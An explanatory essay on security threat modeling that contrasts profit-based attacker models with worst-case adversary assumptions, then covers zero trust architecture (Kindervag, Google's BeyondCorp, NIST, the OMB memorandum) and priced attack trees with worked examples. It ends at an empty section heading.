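The profit condition no longer limits the attacker if his gain is unbounded or his cost is zero. Herley accepts that in either case Alice is back in the traditional model and can't neglect any defense. He argues that gain is never infinite and cost is never exactly zero, but an attacker can come close enough for the condition to have little effect. In his account, spam costs almost nothing to send, so spammers send it to everyone. A government may value a target so highly that no ordinary expense deters it. Between these extremes, anything that reduces the cost of attacking each target lowers T, so more people become worth attacking.

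Herley's argument also covers only attackers who want money. Someone who wants to embarrass a celebrity succeeds as soon as he gets into her account, and he doesn't need a money mule. Florêncio and Herley likewise exclude advanced persistent threats, attackers who act out of revenge, jealousy or curiosity, and anyone who knows the victim. A victim's former husband already knows her dog's name and wants only her account, so the cost of researching a million strangers doesn't deter him.

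## The view that systems should be built for the strongest attacker

Herley and Mickens start from the attackers who exist and ask which of them would find a given person worth attacking. Cryptographers usually give the attacker every advantage they can instead, then try to build a system that is still secure. This practice is older than computers. Four separate arguments support it, though they don't all apply to the same kinds of system.

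### The enemy knows the system

In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published an article on military cryptography. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) lists the article's six requirements for a cipher system. The second, which became famous, is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. Only the key has to stay hidden. If a spy steals a cipher machine, its owners can change their keys the same day, but they cannot quickly replace a secret built into every machine. Petitcolas explains on his website that the designer only has to treat the method as public while creating it, so the rule doesn't require anyone to publish a design.

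Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, stated the rule as "the enemy knows the system". His *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, which began as a confidential report in 1946, considers the objection that real codebreakers often don't know the system. Shannon replied that their ignorance protects less than it seems to, because a codebreaker who can't tell which of three ciphers produced a message can treat the choice of cipher as part of the key. If the ciphers have equally many keys, he has three times as many possibilities to consider, whereas adding one decimal digit to the key would give him ten times as many. Shannon also called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because the enemy eventually learns the system.

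Neither Kerckhoffs nor Shannon required a cipher to withstand an all-powerful attacker. Kerckhoffs wanted ciphers that nobody could break in practice, even if they could be broken mathematically. Shannon did analyze an enemy with unlimited time and manpower, and proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as there are possible messages. The one-time pad achieves this with a random key as long as the message, which Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, considered impractical for most uses. Goldreich (2019), in *On the Foundations of Cryptography*, writes that modern cryptographers may assume a limit on the attacker's computing power but nothing about the attacker's strategy.

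### Attackers look for what the designer missed

Goldreich's reason is that the attacker acts after the designer has finished and will push the system into states the designer thought untypical, so knowing how it usually behaves is little protection. InformIT's textbook chapter *Is There a Security Problem in Computing?* generalizes this as the Principle of Easiest Penetration: defenders should assume that an intruder will use any way in, not necessarily the obvious one or the one they guarded best. The chapter tells of researchers who reported a flaw in a wireless security system to its chief designer. He replied that the attack would work but no attacker would try it.

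Schneier (1998), in *Security Pitfalls in Cryptography*, went further and wrote that a good product must resist "even attacks that haven't been invented yet". (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, has since urged a similar "security mindset" on AI developers.) One recent example was smart cards, which hold a secret key on a chip. Their designers had expected attackers to go after the mathematics of the cipher, but in 1995 it emerged that an attacker could recover private keys for RSA, a widely used cipher, by timing the device's calculations. Schneier's company and others extended the idea to measuring power consumption and radiation, and by 1998 the company had yet to find a card or similar device whose keys it couldn't extract this way. Schneier (1999), in *Risks of Relying on Cryptography*, added the case of a researcher who decrypted RSA-protected messages by exploiting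 the way a standard formatted them, without breaking RSA itself.

This argument is stronger when attackers study the system. The mass attackers Herley describes don't look for each person's weakest point, so a gap that only one person has may go unused for years. But a gap found in one smart card exists in every card of that model, so the search is worth paying for.

On this view, protection should also be even, because strengthening a part that is already strong adds nothing. Schneier's example is a front-door lock. A lock with four pins, each with ten positions, has 10,000 possible keys, and one with ten pins would have 10 billion. But burglars smash windows rather than try keys, and one ring of art thieves in California cut through the walls of houses with a chainsaw.

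### Makers cannot see who will use a product

Diffie and Hellman noted that a channel counts as public when its security is inadequate for the person using it, so some users may regard a telephone line as private and others as public. The line's builder can't know which conversations it will carry.

Protecting every user with one strong design can be cheap. Suppose a product has 100 million users, and a security hole would cost 1,000 of them $5,000 each. The maker can prevent that $5 million loss by fixing the hole for $1 million, or one cent per user. If each user had to buy separate protection for $20, preventing the same loss would cost $2 billion. Almost everyone would be right to refuse, including most of the 1,000, because they don't know they will be victims.

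This is a good argument for strong defaults, since Schneier observed that users may never change weak ones. It is also an argument against keeping a weak mode for people who don't need a strong one. When a product still accepts an old, insecure version of a protocol for compatibility, an attacker can sometimes force both sides of a connection to use it, which exposes the users who do need strong protection.

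The stronger design is harder to justify if it burdens users. Ten extra minutes a year for each of 100 million people comes to nearly 17 million hours, which is a lot of time to spend preventing $5 million in losses. Kerckhoffs recognized this problem in his sixth requirement, that a system be easy to use, without mental strain or a long series of rules. The blog Financial Cryptography (2004) questioned why cryptographers treated his second requirement as more important than the other five, a fair complaint about products that ordinary people must operate.

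### Attacks improve while the product stays the same

In *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks*, Schneier (1997) advised designers to leave a margin for error: "Assume your adversaries are better than they are." He expected any comprehensive system to remain in use for five years or more. In that time, attackers would get smarter, computers would get faster, and the system would be more rewarding to attack if it became popular. He thought there would be no time to upgrade systems in the field.

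Software makers now routinely send out updates over the internet, so the argument is weaker for a web browser than it was in 1997. It still applies to a chip inside a bank card and to a standard that thousands of companies would have to change together. Böhme and Moore's advice to wait and see which weakness attackers use is less attractive for these, because late repairs cost so much. Waiting is even harder to justify for encrypted messages, because an eavesdropper can store a copy today and read it when methods improve, and no software update will protect a message he already has.

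A margin helps only against the kind of progress the designer had in mind. A longer key resists faster computers for longer, but it would not have protected the smart cards from an attacker who measured how long their computations took. Nobody can test a product against an attack that doesn't exist yet, so designers can't meet Schneier's demand literally. In the same 1998 essay, he wrote that every system would be successfully attacked sooner or later, probably in an unexpected way, and that systems should therefore be able to detect the attack, contain it and recover. For example, someone who takes apart one smart card and learns its secrets should gain nothing that helps them attack other cards.

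### Solving the hardest case once

Public-key cryptography is the best example of how a pessimistic assumption can make a designer's work easier. Until the 1970s, two people had to share a key, perhaps by courier, before they could exchange encrypted messages. A network of n users has (n² − n)/2 pairs who might want to talk, or 499,500 for 1,000 users. Diffie and Hellman thought it unrealistic to expect new business contacts to wait for a courier.

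The usual model for delivering keys assumed a channel that the enemy could not read and could not alter without someone noticing. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle kept the protection against alteration but assumed that the enemy had "perfect knowledge of everything that is sent over this channel". He therefore didn't have to judge how likely the enemy was to be listening, as someone looking for safer and faster channels would.

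It sounds hopeless, but Diffie and Hellman found a method that works under this assumption. Here it is with very small numbers:

1. Alice and Bob openly agree on two numbers, 17 and 3.
2. Alice secretly picks 6. She computes 3⁶ = 729, divides by 17, and sends Bob the remainder, 15.
3. Bob secretly picks 7. He computes 3⁷ = 2,187, divides by 17, and sends Alice the remainder, 11.
4. Alice raises Bob's 11 to her secret power 6, and Bob raises Alice's 15 to his secret power 7. After dividing by 17, both have a remainder of 8, which is their shared key.

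The eavesdropper has seen 17, 3, 15 and 11, which are small enough that he can find the secret powers by trying them all. Nobody knows a way to do this in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

Because the method assumes a wiretap on every line, it works just as well on untapped lines, and no one has to find out which are which. A designer who had instead estimated the chance of a wiretap would have had to redo the estimate for every new kind of network.

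Assuming a strong attacker also makes a cipher easier to judge. Diffie and Hellman ranked attacks by what the codebreaker has: only encrypted messages, some encrypted messages together with the originals, or the encrypted form of any text he chooses. He could get the last by, for example, sending a company a proposal that its staff will encrypt and forward to headquarters. A weak cipher can be hard to analyze when the codebreaker has only encrypted messages, yet fail immediately against the stronger attacks. If a cipher resists those attacks, its users also need fewer precautions. A company can encrypt a press release and later publish it without helping anyone read its other messages.

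But a solution to the hardest case covers only cases that are easier in the same respect. The key exchange assumes an attacker who can read every message, and on its own it fails against one who can also replace them. Such an attacker could agree on one key with Alice and another with Bob, then read everything as he passed it along. *Internet Threat Model Evolution* (Arkko, 2020) recounts that the IETF's 2003 threat model similarly assumes the worst about the channel but not about the computers at each end. Protecting the channel against the strongest attacker doesn't help someone whose laptop is already infected. Lazanski, in a draft document on the same threat model, complained that it had led engineers to put the security of communications above all else while attacks on those computers rose sharply. The rise doesn't prove that the threat model was to blame, since attackers had their own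 reasons to go after computers.

The approach also requires that a practical defense against the strongest attacker exists. Even in cryptography, this is partly taken on faith. Goldreich writes that almost all of the field depends on functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and that nobody has proved such functions exist. He justifies assuming they do by citing the combined belief of hundreds or thousands of researchers. Nobody has a comparable justification for assuming that a whole laptop or company network can be defended this way.

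### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a dental practice has $3,000 for security. It could require a second proof of identity at login, keep backups offline, or buy encrypted telephones, but it can't afford all three. A worst-case adversary will get in through whatever the practice leaves undone. Herley argued that assuming such an adversary therefore gives the owner no basis for choosing. She needs to know which attacks dental practices suffer and what they lose as a result.

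Telling a defender to consider every means of entry only lengthens the list of threats. In the 1997 essay in which he urged designers to assume the worst, Schneier also wrote that criminal attacks are often opportunistic, and that a system often only has to be more secure than the next one. He added that threat models let both designers and consumers decide which security measures they need.

### Whether defenders have to be perfect

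Schneier's 1997 and 1998 essays both include the saying, still common among security people, that defenders must protect against everything while an attacker needs only one flaw. The software engineer Alex Gaynor called it false and harmful in a 2018 essay, *The worst truism in information security*. No system of any size is free of vulnerabilities, so if one vulnerability made a system insecure, every system would be insecure and there would be no point in trying to secure them. Gaynor thinks skilled practitioners reason more like economists, asking what a break-in would cost the attacker, what skills it would take and what the attacker would gain.

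Many useful measures remove no vulnerabilities. Sandboxing confines a program, so an attacker who takes it over needs another flaw to get further. Storing passwords in scrambled form makes a stolen password file less useful. Monitoring is designed on the assumption that someone will get in, and so is zero trust, an architecture that checks each request even if it comes from inside the network. Gaynor argues that monitoring reverses the saying, because one mistake by the attacker can alert the defender.

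If an intruder has to take ten steps inside a network, and each has an independent 10% chance of raising an alarm, he gets through unnoticed only about 35% of the time. At 20% per step, he gets through unnoticed about 11% of the time. The defender must also respond to an alarm before the intruder gets what he came for.

This reply is convincing for a company network, but less so for encryption. Diffie and Hellman pointed out that listening to a radio signal is passive, and the codebreaker then works on his own computers, where he can fail a million times without raising an alarm. If he breaks the cipher, the defender has no later chance to stop him. That may be why people who design ciphers find the demand for perfection more natural than people who run networks do.

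Gaynor also warned that his own approach can go wrong. A defender who overestimates her ability to detect intruders, or underestimates what they can spend, may conclude after careful analysis that her system is secure enough when it isn't. If she plans for novices but is attacked by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, she is in trouble, so "conservatism is a virtue". He added that developers tend to overestimate how hard their defenses are to bypass, and wanted them to test this by having people attack the system instead of guessing.

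## Assuming that the attacker is already inside

A designer who follows the "assume breach" rule supposes that an attacker already controls an account or machine inside the system, and asks how much the attacker can reach from there. Monitoring and zero trust, which checks even requests from inside the network, both follow this rule.

Assuming that the attacker is already inside is a partial return to the worst-case adversary. The designer stops estimating how likely an attacker is to get past the outer defenses, much as Merkle stopped estimating the chance of a wiretap. But she stays realistic about what the intruder can do once inside, because if he could do anything, there would be no point in limiting what each account can reach.

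The assumption is also true for many organizations. The bank clerks in Anderson's survey and Manning at the US government already had inside access before they did anything wrong.

### Kindervag and the soft center

The term "zero trust" comes from John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research company Forrester. In *No More Chewy Centers*, Kindervag (2010) recalled an old saying that a network should be like an M&M, with a hard shell and a soft center. He thought this no longer worked because anyone who got through the shell could reach everything. Firewalls came with one socket labeled "trusted" and another labeled "untrusted". He wanted companies to treat both as untrusted, give each person only the access the job requires, and inspect and log traffic inside the network as well as at its edge. The Jericho Forum, an industry group, had already argued in 2004 against relying on a single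 barrier around a large network.

Kindervag's main example was Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software for credit bureaus. He had access to the clients' passwords, and a crime ring offered him $60 for each credit report. He left the job in 2000, but a laptop he had programmed let his partners keep downloading reports until 2002. The US government estimated that they stole about 30,000 identities and caused direct losses of at least $2.7 million. The bureaus never noticed the theft. Ford Motor Credit, one of their customers, discovered it after checking its bills and hearing complaints from victims.

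Closing Cummings's own account would not have stopped this, because the thieves were using clients' passwords. Accepting requests only from a client's registered computer might have stopped it, and so might an alarm when one client suddenly ordered far more reports than usual.

Kindervag also listed 26 breaches by malicious insiders in the first half of 2010. The list proves that malicious insiders exist, but he gave no matching count of attacks from outside, so a company can't use the list to decide how to divide its budget between the two.

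### Google after Aurora

In late 2009, intruders broke into Google in an attack later called Operation Aurora. Google disclosed the attack on January 12, 2010, saying it had come from China and that the attackers had stolen intellectual property. They had targeted at least 20 organizations, according to *9 Years After* (Ellis, 2019). Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, cited the attack in a speech as an example of how the company "got it wrong".

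Aurora led Google to rethink its internal security, according to *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a website about the resulting system, BeyondCorp. In Google's own first paper on the system, *BeyondCorp*, Ward and Beyer (2014) don't mention Aurora and write only that Google's experience had proved that faith in the internal network was misplaced. They recommend assuming that this network is as dangerous as the public internet.

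Google took the assumption literally and began moving its internal applications onto the internet, behind a gateway that checks every request. An employee in a Google building gets no more access than one in a coffee shop. When an engineer opens Google's internal code-review tool, her laptop presents a certificate that identifies it, and she signs in with a password and a second proof of identity. The gateway then checks that she belongs to the engineering group, that Google manages the laptop, and that she and the laptop both have a high enough trust level. A laptop that has missed recent updates may have a lower trust level.

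Moving everyone at once could have stopped people from working, so Google installed a program on employees' devices that recorded which traffic the new network would have blocked. It turned on blocking for a device only if more than 99.99% of the device's traffic over 30 days would have passed. The device then had to run for another 30 days with blocking on before it was ready to move. Ward and Beyer reported that large groups of users had moved with no effect on their productivity, though they expected some older programs to take much longer. The work also required service desks, tools for diagnosing refused requests and an internal publicity campaign, according to Google's *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN*.

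### One request, step by step

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a vendor-neutral description of the approach, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020). It compares an ordinary network to an airport, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is trusted and can wander around the terminal. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to the thing it protects, so the trusted area behind it is small.

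One of their examples is an employee who wants to use the human resources database from a company laptop. In one common arrangement, her request goes through these steps:

1. A program on the laptop sends the request to the policy administrator, which forwards it to the policy engine. The engine is the software that grants or refuses access.
2. The engine establishes who is asking. It uses the result of her login, including any second proof of identity, and looks up her role and permissions.
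3. It checks the laptop against the company's inventory. An unknown machine, a missing update or unapproved software can lead to a refusal or to more limited access.
4. It makes a decision, which can also depend on how sensitive the database is, the time and place of the request, her past behavior, and reports of current attacks.
5. If the engine approves, the policy administrator tells a gateway in front of the database to open an encrypted connection. Approval for this database doesn't give her access to any other system. The connection closes when she finishes, when it times out, or when something triggers an alert.
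6. The system logs the request, the decision and the traffic, and the engine can use these records in later decisions.

In the fourth step, the company can either require a request to meet every criterion or have the engine add up a score. Suppose, with invented figures, that a correct login earns 40 points, a registered and updated device 30, and normal behavior 30, and that access to the database requires 65. The employee scores 100. A thief who uses her login during office hours, on his own laptop, scores 70 and gets in. Requiring a registered device would have kept him out. Scores adapt more easily to unusual situations, but they let a strong result on one check make up for failing another.

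The engine can also evaluate each request on its own or take recent history into account. Rose and colleagues give the example of an employee who normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day. An engine that tracks this history can raise an alert if she suddenly opens more than 100. It would be much less likely to flag someone who used her account to copy 30 records a day, even though he would have 6,000 after 200 working days.

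### Limiting what a stolen login can reach

The case for assuming a breach is partly arithmetic. A hypothetical company has 200 internal systems, such as file stores and databases. Each year there is a 10% chance that someone steals an employee's login, and any login opens all 200. The expected number of systems exposed each year is the chance of a theft multiplied by the number of systems the login opens, which is 20.

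| | Yearly chance of theft | Systems reached | Expected systems exposed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open internal network | 10% | 200 | 20 |
| Better protection against theft | 5% | 200 | 10 |
| Access limited to what the job needs | 10% | 6 | 0.6 |

Halving the reach would do as much good as halving the chance of theft. Limiting reach is the better choice in this example because most employees never needed the other 194 systems, and the company can remove their access without preventing anyone from working. To get the same result by preventing theft, it would have to reduce the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 0.3%.

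The calculation treats all systems as equally valuable, which they rarely are. Suppose one of the 200 is a customer database whose theft would cost $1 million, and the others would cost $1,000 each. The expected loss on the open network is $119,900 a year. If the stolen login belongs to someone whose six systems don't include the database, limiting access reduces this to $600. If they do include it, the expected loss is still $100,500. Rose and colleagues expect attackers to respond by targeting the accounts that can reach what they want.

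The limit must also confine the intruder to the six systems after the theft. If one of them stores passwords for the rest, he can move from system to system until he reaches all 200. The company therefore has to restrict connections between systems, which is more work than removing names from an access list.

### What an intruder can still do

A thief with an employee's login and company laptop can still open whatever that employee can, and a dishonest employee already has both. Kindervag describes Cynthia Whitehead, who marked more than a dozen former employees of the staffing company Randstad as working again and collected their wages, about $300,000 over three years. He uses the case to show that companies trust insiders too much. But Whitehead's job included access to the payroll, so a policy engine that checked only her identity, device and role would probably have approved each request.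 Someone would have had to notice the strange pattern, or the company could have required a second person to approve payroll changes.

The name "zero trust" is also somewhat misleading, because the architecture still requires trust in the policy engine. An attacker who controls it, or the policy administrator that carries out its decisions, can grant himself access. A worst-case adversary would do this, so the architecture offers no protection against him. Rose and colleagues recommend monitoring these components and auditing every change to them. They also point out that if these components fail, the whole company could be unable to work, even without an attacker.

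Attackers can also look for the parts of a network that the company hasn't yet converted to zero trust. Rose and colleagues expect most organizations to run zero trust alongside older perimeter defenses for an indefinite period, which leaves those parts open to attackers for a long time.

### The US government's deadline

In May 2021 President Biden ordered federal agencies to plan a move to zero trust. *Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles* (Young, 2022), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, set out the requirements the following January. It gave agencies until the end of September 2024 to compile a complete inventory of their devices, encrypt internal web traffic, and treat every application as if it were connected to the internet. They also had to consider at least one piece of information about the user's device, as well as the user's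 identity, when granting access.

The memorandum is especially detailed about logins. Many organizations send a one-time code to an employee's phone as a second proof of identity, but criminals can collect the code through a fake login page and use it immediately. Young noted that they can automate this attack and run it cheaply on a large scale. She required agency staff to use methods that resist phishing, such as government identity cards or the Web Authentication standard, which are designed to keep login secrets from a site that imitates the real one. Graham similarly advised assuming that employees will type their passwords into a criminal's website, though a code sent by text message would no longer be enough.

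Pessimism about attackers doesn't always mean more work for users, and some of the changes made life easier for staff. Agencies had to stop requiring regular password changes and special characters in passwords, because these rules lead people to choose weaker passwords. Young also wanted users to be able to sign in once and then move between applications.

Funding was less certain, since Young told agencies to pay for their priorities in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 from their own budgets or from other sources, such as a government technology fund. The goal was also modest. The Office of Management and Budget's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022) calls it "a shared baseline of early zero trust maturity" and says the full move will take several years, so an agency that met every target on time would still have been near the beginning.

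### Whether it reduces losses

Most of the government's targets measure what an agency has installed. An agency can count how many staff use phishing-resistant logins, but that count doesn't measure how many intrusions it avoided or how far an intruder would get. Rose and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers still had to develop ways to compare zero trust's success with that of older strategies. They also found no rigorous study of how people behave in a company that uses zero trust, although earlier research suggested that too many security demands make employees less productive.

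After inviting vendors to present their products, Rose and colleagues concluded that the technology was not yet ready for widespread adoption. No vendor sold everything a company needed, and products often communicated through proprietary interfaces that their owners could change. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023) describes working systems that NIST and a group of collaborators were building from products already on the market. Such a project can show that the products work together, but that does not establish that a company using them loses less to intruders.

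*Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, July 2026), written by two Google executives, calls the company's adoption of BeyondCorp a success that made its users safer, and presents a new approach to go beyond it. It describes the years after the 2014 paper as a "near decade-long push" to establish zero trust as the model for company networks. Their judgment is useful evidence that a large company can work this way for years, but weaker evidence of how many break-ins the system prevented, because nobody can observe what would have happened to Google without it.

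Comparing companies is difficult too. A company that adopts zero trust is likely to replace old software and hire security staff at the same time, so a fall in losses could have several causes. An intrusion that never gets past one laptop also rarely makes the news, so public reports cover many more intrusions that spread than intrusions that were contained.

The case for limiting access therefore rests more on reasoning than on measured results. The reasoning is fairly strong where employees have access they never use, because the company loses little by removing it. It is weaker for an expensive system that scores every request, where the company would want to know how many attacks the scoring catches and how often it blocks legitimate work.

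### A label that sells products

Zero trust quickly became a selling point. In Computerworld's *What is Zero Trust?* (2018), a Forrester analyst said that 17 of every 20 calls he received were about it. Microsoft publishes a guide to meeting the OMB memorandum's identity requirements with its own product, Entra ID. Kindervag's report had recommended a category of monitoring tools that Forrester had defined. Palo Alto Networks, which sells network security products, hosts a copy of the report.

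Rose and colleagues describe zero trust as a set of principles that a company can't adopt simply by replacing its technology, and they note that many organizations already have some of the elements. A company can begin by finding out who has access to what and removing the access nobody needs, which may not require buying anything. But it can't check every request without software, so a product can be useful even though the vendor has an interest in selling it. Buyers can ask which of the six steps the product performs and what the company must still do itself.

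Cost is a more serious objection. Forrester's *A Look Back At Zero Trust* acknowledges that many organizations find the approach too hard, slow or expensive, but argues that it will save them money in the long run. Kindervag had also predicted lower costs. However, Forrester sells advice on the subject, and the savings depend heavily on an organization's size.

Suppose cleaning up each exposed system costs $5,000. The invented company with 200 systems reduced its expected exposure from 20 systems a year to 0.6, which saves $97,000 a year. A dental practice might have the same 10% yearly chance of a stolen login but only eight systems, six of which every employee needs. Limiting access reduces its expected exposure from 0.8 systems a year to 0.6, which saves $1,000 a year. That wouldn't pay for a policy engine and someone to run it, and nobody at the practice has time to read the logs.

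A small organization can use the assumption without building the architecture. If its software runs in the cloud, it can set permissions for each person. Rose and colleagues think basing access on identity works well with cloud services, because customers often can't install their own security components on them. The organization can also keep a list of its few laptops, and have the owner use an ordinary account for email and a separate one for changing settings. Then a criminal who steals the receptionist's password can open the appointment book but can't delete the backups.

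## Pricing attacks to decide which ones to defend against

The dental practice with $3,000 for security has to choose among defenses, and it can't do so by assuming a worst-case adversary. It can instead estimate what each attack would cost the attacker and defend against the ones a plausible attacker could afford. In 1999 Schneier proposed doing this with an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top. The goal branches into the ways of reaching it, which branch into smaller steps until each step is simple enough to price.

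### Opening a safe

In Schneier's example, the goal is to open a safe. A burglar could pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange for someone to install the safe badly so that he can open it later. He could find the combination written down or get it from the owner, perhaps with a bribe. Any one of these is enough. Eavesdropping takes two steps, because the burglar has to both listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it.

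The analyst prices the lowest steps first and works upward with two rules:

- Where the attacker has alternatives, the price is that of the cheapest one, since he can choose it.
- Where he needs several steps together, the price is their sum.

If listening in cost $30,000 and getting the owner to say the combination cost $45,000, eavesdropping would cost $75,000. If a bribe cost $20,000, getting the combination from the owner would cost only $20,000, because the attacker could bribe the owner instead of eavesdropping.

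The analyst can then prune the tree by dropping attacks that cost more than they're worth. If the contents of the safe are worth only $100,000, Schneier would worry only about attacks that cost less than that. This is Herley's profit condition applied to one target. Value here means value to the attacker. A diary has no resale price, but a blackmailer might pay a lot for it.

A priced tree also lets the owner test a defense on paper. Among the attacks that need no special equipment, the cheapest is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. Schneier supposes that the owner pays this person more, which raises the bribe to $80,000. The cheapest attack then costs only $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten someone. A smaller pay raise that brought the bribe to $60,000 would have protected the safe just as well. Neither raise would protect it from a burglar who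 brings cutting tools.

### Key length in PGP

Schneier also drew a tree for reading a message encrypted with the email program PGP. One branch is breaking the RSA cipher. An attacker could also record what the victim types, alter the program on her hard drive, film her screen with a hidden camera, or guess her passphrase, and some of these are much easier than breaking the cipher. Yet people who worried about PGP's security generally focused on key length, such as whether to use a 1,024-bit or a 2,048-bit RSA key.

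Doubling the key length makes an already expensive attack more expensive but doesn't change the cost of the cheapest attack. This is the same mistake as adding pins to a front-door lock when burglars get in by smashing windows.

The conclusion holds for an attacker who wants to read one person's mail. He would have to pay for a hidden camera for each additional victim, but an eavesdropper who found a cheap way to break 1,024-bit keys could use it on every message he had stored. Reading everyone's mail is a different goal, and each goal needs its own attack tree.

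### One customer file and three budgets

Suppose an attacker wants to copy a company's customer file and has three ways to do it (the prices are invented). He can log in as an employee, which takes a phishing email to get the employee's password ($300) and a way past the second login step ($2,000). He can bribe an employee for $50,000. Or he can pay $500,000 for a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about.

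| Attack | Price at first | Price after two improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Phish a password and beat the second login step | $2,300 | $80,300 |
| Bribe an employee | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Use an unknown software flaw | $500,000 | $500,000 |

An attacker with $1,000 can't copy the file. He can afford the phishing email, but he can't use the password it gets him. An attacker with $60,000 can log in or pay the bribe, so the company has to defend against both. If he were its only concern, it would be wasting any money it spent on the software flaw. An attacker with an unlimited budget can log in, pay the bribe, or exploit the software flaw.

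Now suppose the company buys login hardware that raises the cost of beating the second step to $80,000. It also restricts the file to a few well-paid managers, who would want $100,000. The cheapest attack then costs $80,300, which the attacker with $60,000 cannot afford.

The company needs both improvements to stop the attacker. With only the new hardware, he would pay the $50,000 bribe, and with only the restriction, he would keep logging in for $2,300. The hardware alone would have been enough against an attacker with $10,000, who could not afford the bribe.

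An attacker with an unlimited budget still gets in, even though the attack now costs $80,300 instead of $2,300. The higher cost might matter to an intelligence agency, which has other targets to spend the money on.

### Forgotten attacks and falling prices

The calculation covers only the attacks that someone thought of. Adam Shostack (2014), in his textbook *Threat Modeling*, gives the example of a burglar who pours liquid nitrogen on the safe and hits it with a hammer. People drawing a tree may ask how else someone could open the safe and still never think of this, and they can't know how many branches the tree should have. Schneier recommends giving the tree to someone else to extend, repeatedly and perhaps over several months, but accepts that it may still be missing attacks.

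Suppose the company forgot that an outside firm keeps a backup of the customer file, and that an attacker could spend $4,000 to trick the firm's staff into releasing it. The cheapest attack then costs $4,000, even after both improvements. A forgotten alternative can only make the system look safer than it is, and it does so when it costs less than every attack already on the tree.

Prices also change after the company has finished its tree. If flaws become easier to find, the unknown flaw might cost $40,000 instead of $500,000. This would not have changed the cheapest attack before the two improvements, when logging in cost $2,300. Now the flaw becomes the cheapest attack, and the attacker with $60,000 can get in again, even though the company has changed nothing since.

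The company could then put the file behind a second system, so that the attacker needs another flaw to reach it. If the second flaw also costs $40,000, the attack costs $80,000 and he again can't afford it. This works only if the two systems don't share a flaw.

For this reason, it is risky to delete a branch just because the attack is too expensive today. Shostack suggests marking the branches that don't need further analysis and leaving them on the diagram, so people can see that someone considered them. The company could then recalculate in a few minutes when it heard that flaws had become cheaper.

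### When the arithmetic works

Schneier described his rules informally. Mauw and Oostdijk (2005), in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, worked out when those rules give correct answers. They treat a tree as a list of complete attacks, each a collection of steps, so two trees that produce the same list are equivalent even if they are drawn differently. This is useful because people organize attacks differently. Shostack describes a team studying threats to US elections that tried to sort its threats into a tree as a group and couldn't, so individuals did it.

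The cheapest-attack calculation gives the same result for every such tree because addition distributes over taking a minimum:

x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z)

If an attacker needs both a $300 password and a way past the second step, which costs either $2,000 or $5,000, the analyst can pick the cheaper way and then add $300, or add $300 to each and then pick the lower total. Both methods give $2,300. Other measures need other rules. For example, when an attack requires several steps, the skill it takes is the skill needed for the hardest step, not the sum.

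The cost of defending follows a different pattern. A company can stop one attack by blocking whichever step is cheapest to block, but adding up those costs across attacks can overstate the total, because one defense may stop several attacks. Suppose an attacker has to steal a password and then get past a second step in one of two ways. Preventing password theft would cost $10,000, and blocking the two ways past the second step would cost $6,000 and $7,000. Working up the tree, the company compares $10,000 with $13,000 and chooses to prevent password theft. If it instead lists the two attacks separately and chooses the cheapest defense against each, it pays $13,000. Mauw and Oostdijk use this measure as an example of one that analysts can't calculate from the bottom of the tree upward. To find the lowest total, the company has to compare whole sets of defenses.

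Pruning can also remove attacks that an analyst wants to see. Removing every item above a budget is safe, because if an attack costs less than $60,000, so does each of its steps. But suppose the analyst wants only attacks that cost between $1,000 and $60,000. If he removes every item outside that range, he loses the $2,300 attack, because one of its steps is a $300 phishing email. Mauw and Oostdijk's condition for safe pruning excludes filters like this one.

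A less obvious error is to overstate the price of an attack when one step serves two parts of it. Suppose the customer file is encrypted, so a thief needs both the file and its key. He can get each one with a separate trick that costs $2,500, or he can take over an administrator's account for $3,000 and get both. The usual method adds up the cheapest way to get each part, which gives $5,000. The real price is $3,000, because he pays for the account only once. In Mauw and Oostdijk's main definition, a repeated step counts each time, which is right for a bribe that he has to pay twice. They note that counting it once requires an operation that leaves a value unchanged when it is combined with itself, and addition doesn't do that. An analyst who suspects shared steps therefore has to price complete attacks.

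### Adding the defender's moves

An ordinary attack tree shows a defense only as a change in the price of an attack. An attack-defense tree gives each defense its own node and puts the attacker's possible responses below it.

Suppose the company has bought its login hardware. An attacker might phone the help desk, pretend to be an employee who has lost her device, and get a replacement for $1,500 instead of defeating the hardware for $80,000. The whole login attack then costs $1,800, less than it did before the company spent anything. The company could respond by having the help desk call the employee's manager before issuing a replacement. Drawing these moves makes it harder to overlook that the cost of getting past the hardware also depends on how the help desk issues replacements.

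Researchers had been extending the original attack tree model for twenty years when Wideł, Audinot and colleagues (2019) surveyed formal work on it. People still use attack-defense trees on new systems. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) applies them to a healthcare system built around a language model, covering attacks on the web application and outside tools as well as the model.

*ADTool* (2013) describes a program that does these calculations. Several specialists can enter values for the parts they know, and the program recalculates the tree whenever one of them changes a figure. Each step starts at what the program's designers call the worst case, such as infinite cost. When the cost is the attacker's, that is the best case for the defender, because the program treats any step nobody fills in as an attack that no one can afford.

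### Whether the prices are reliable

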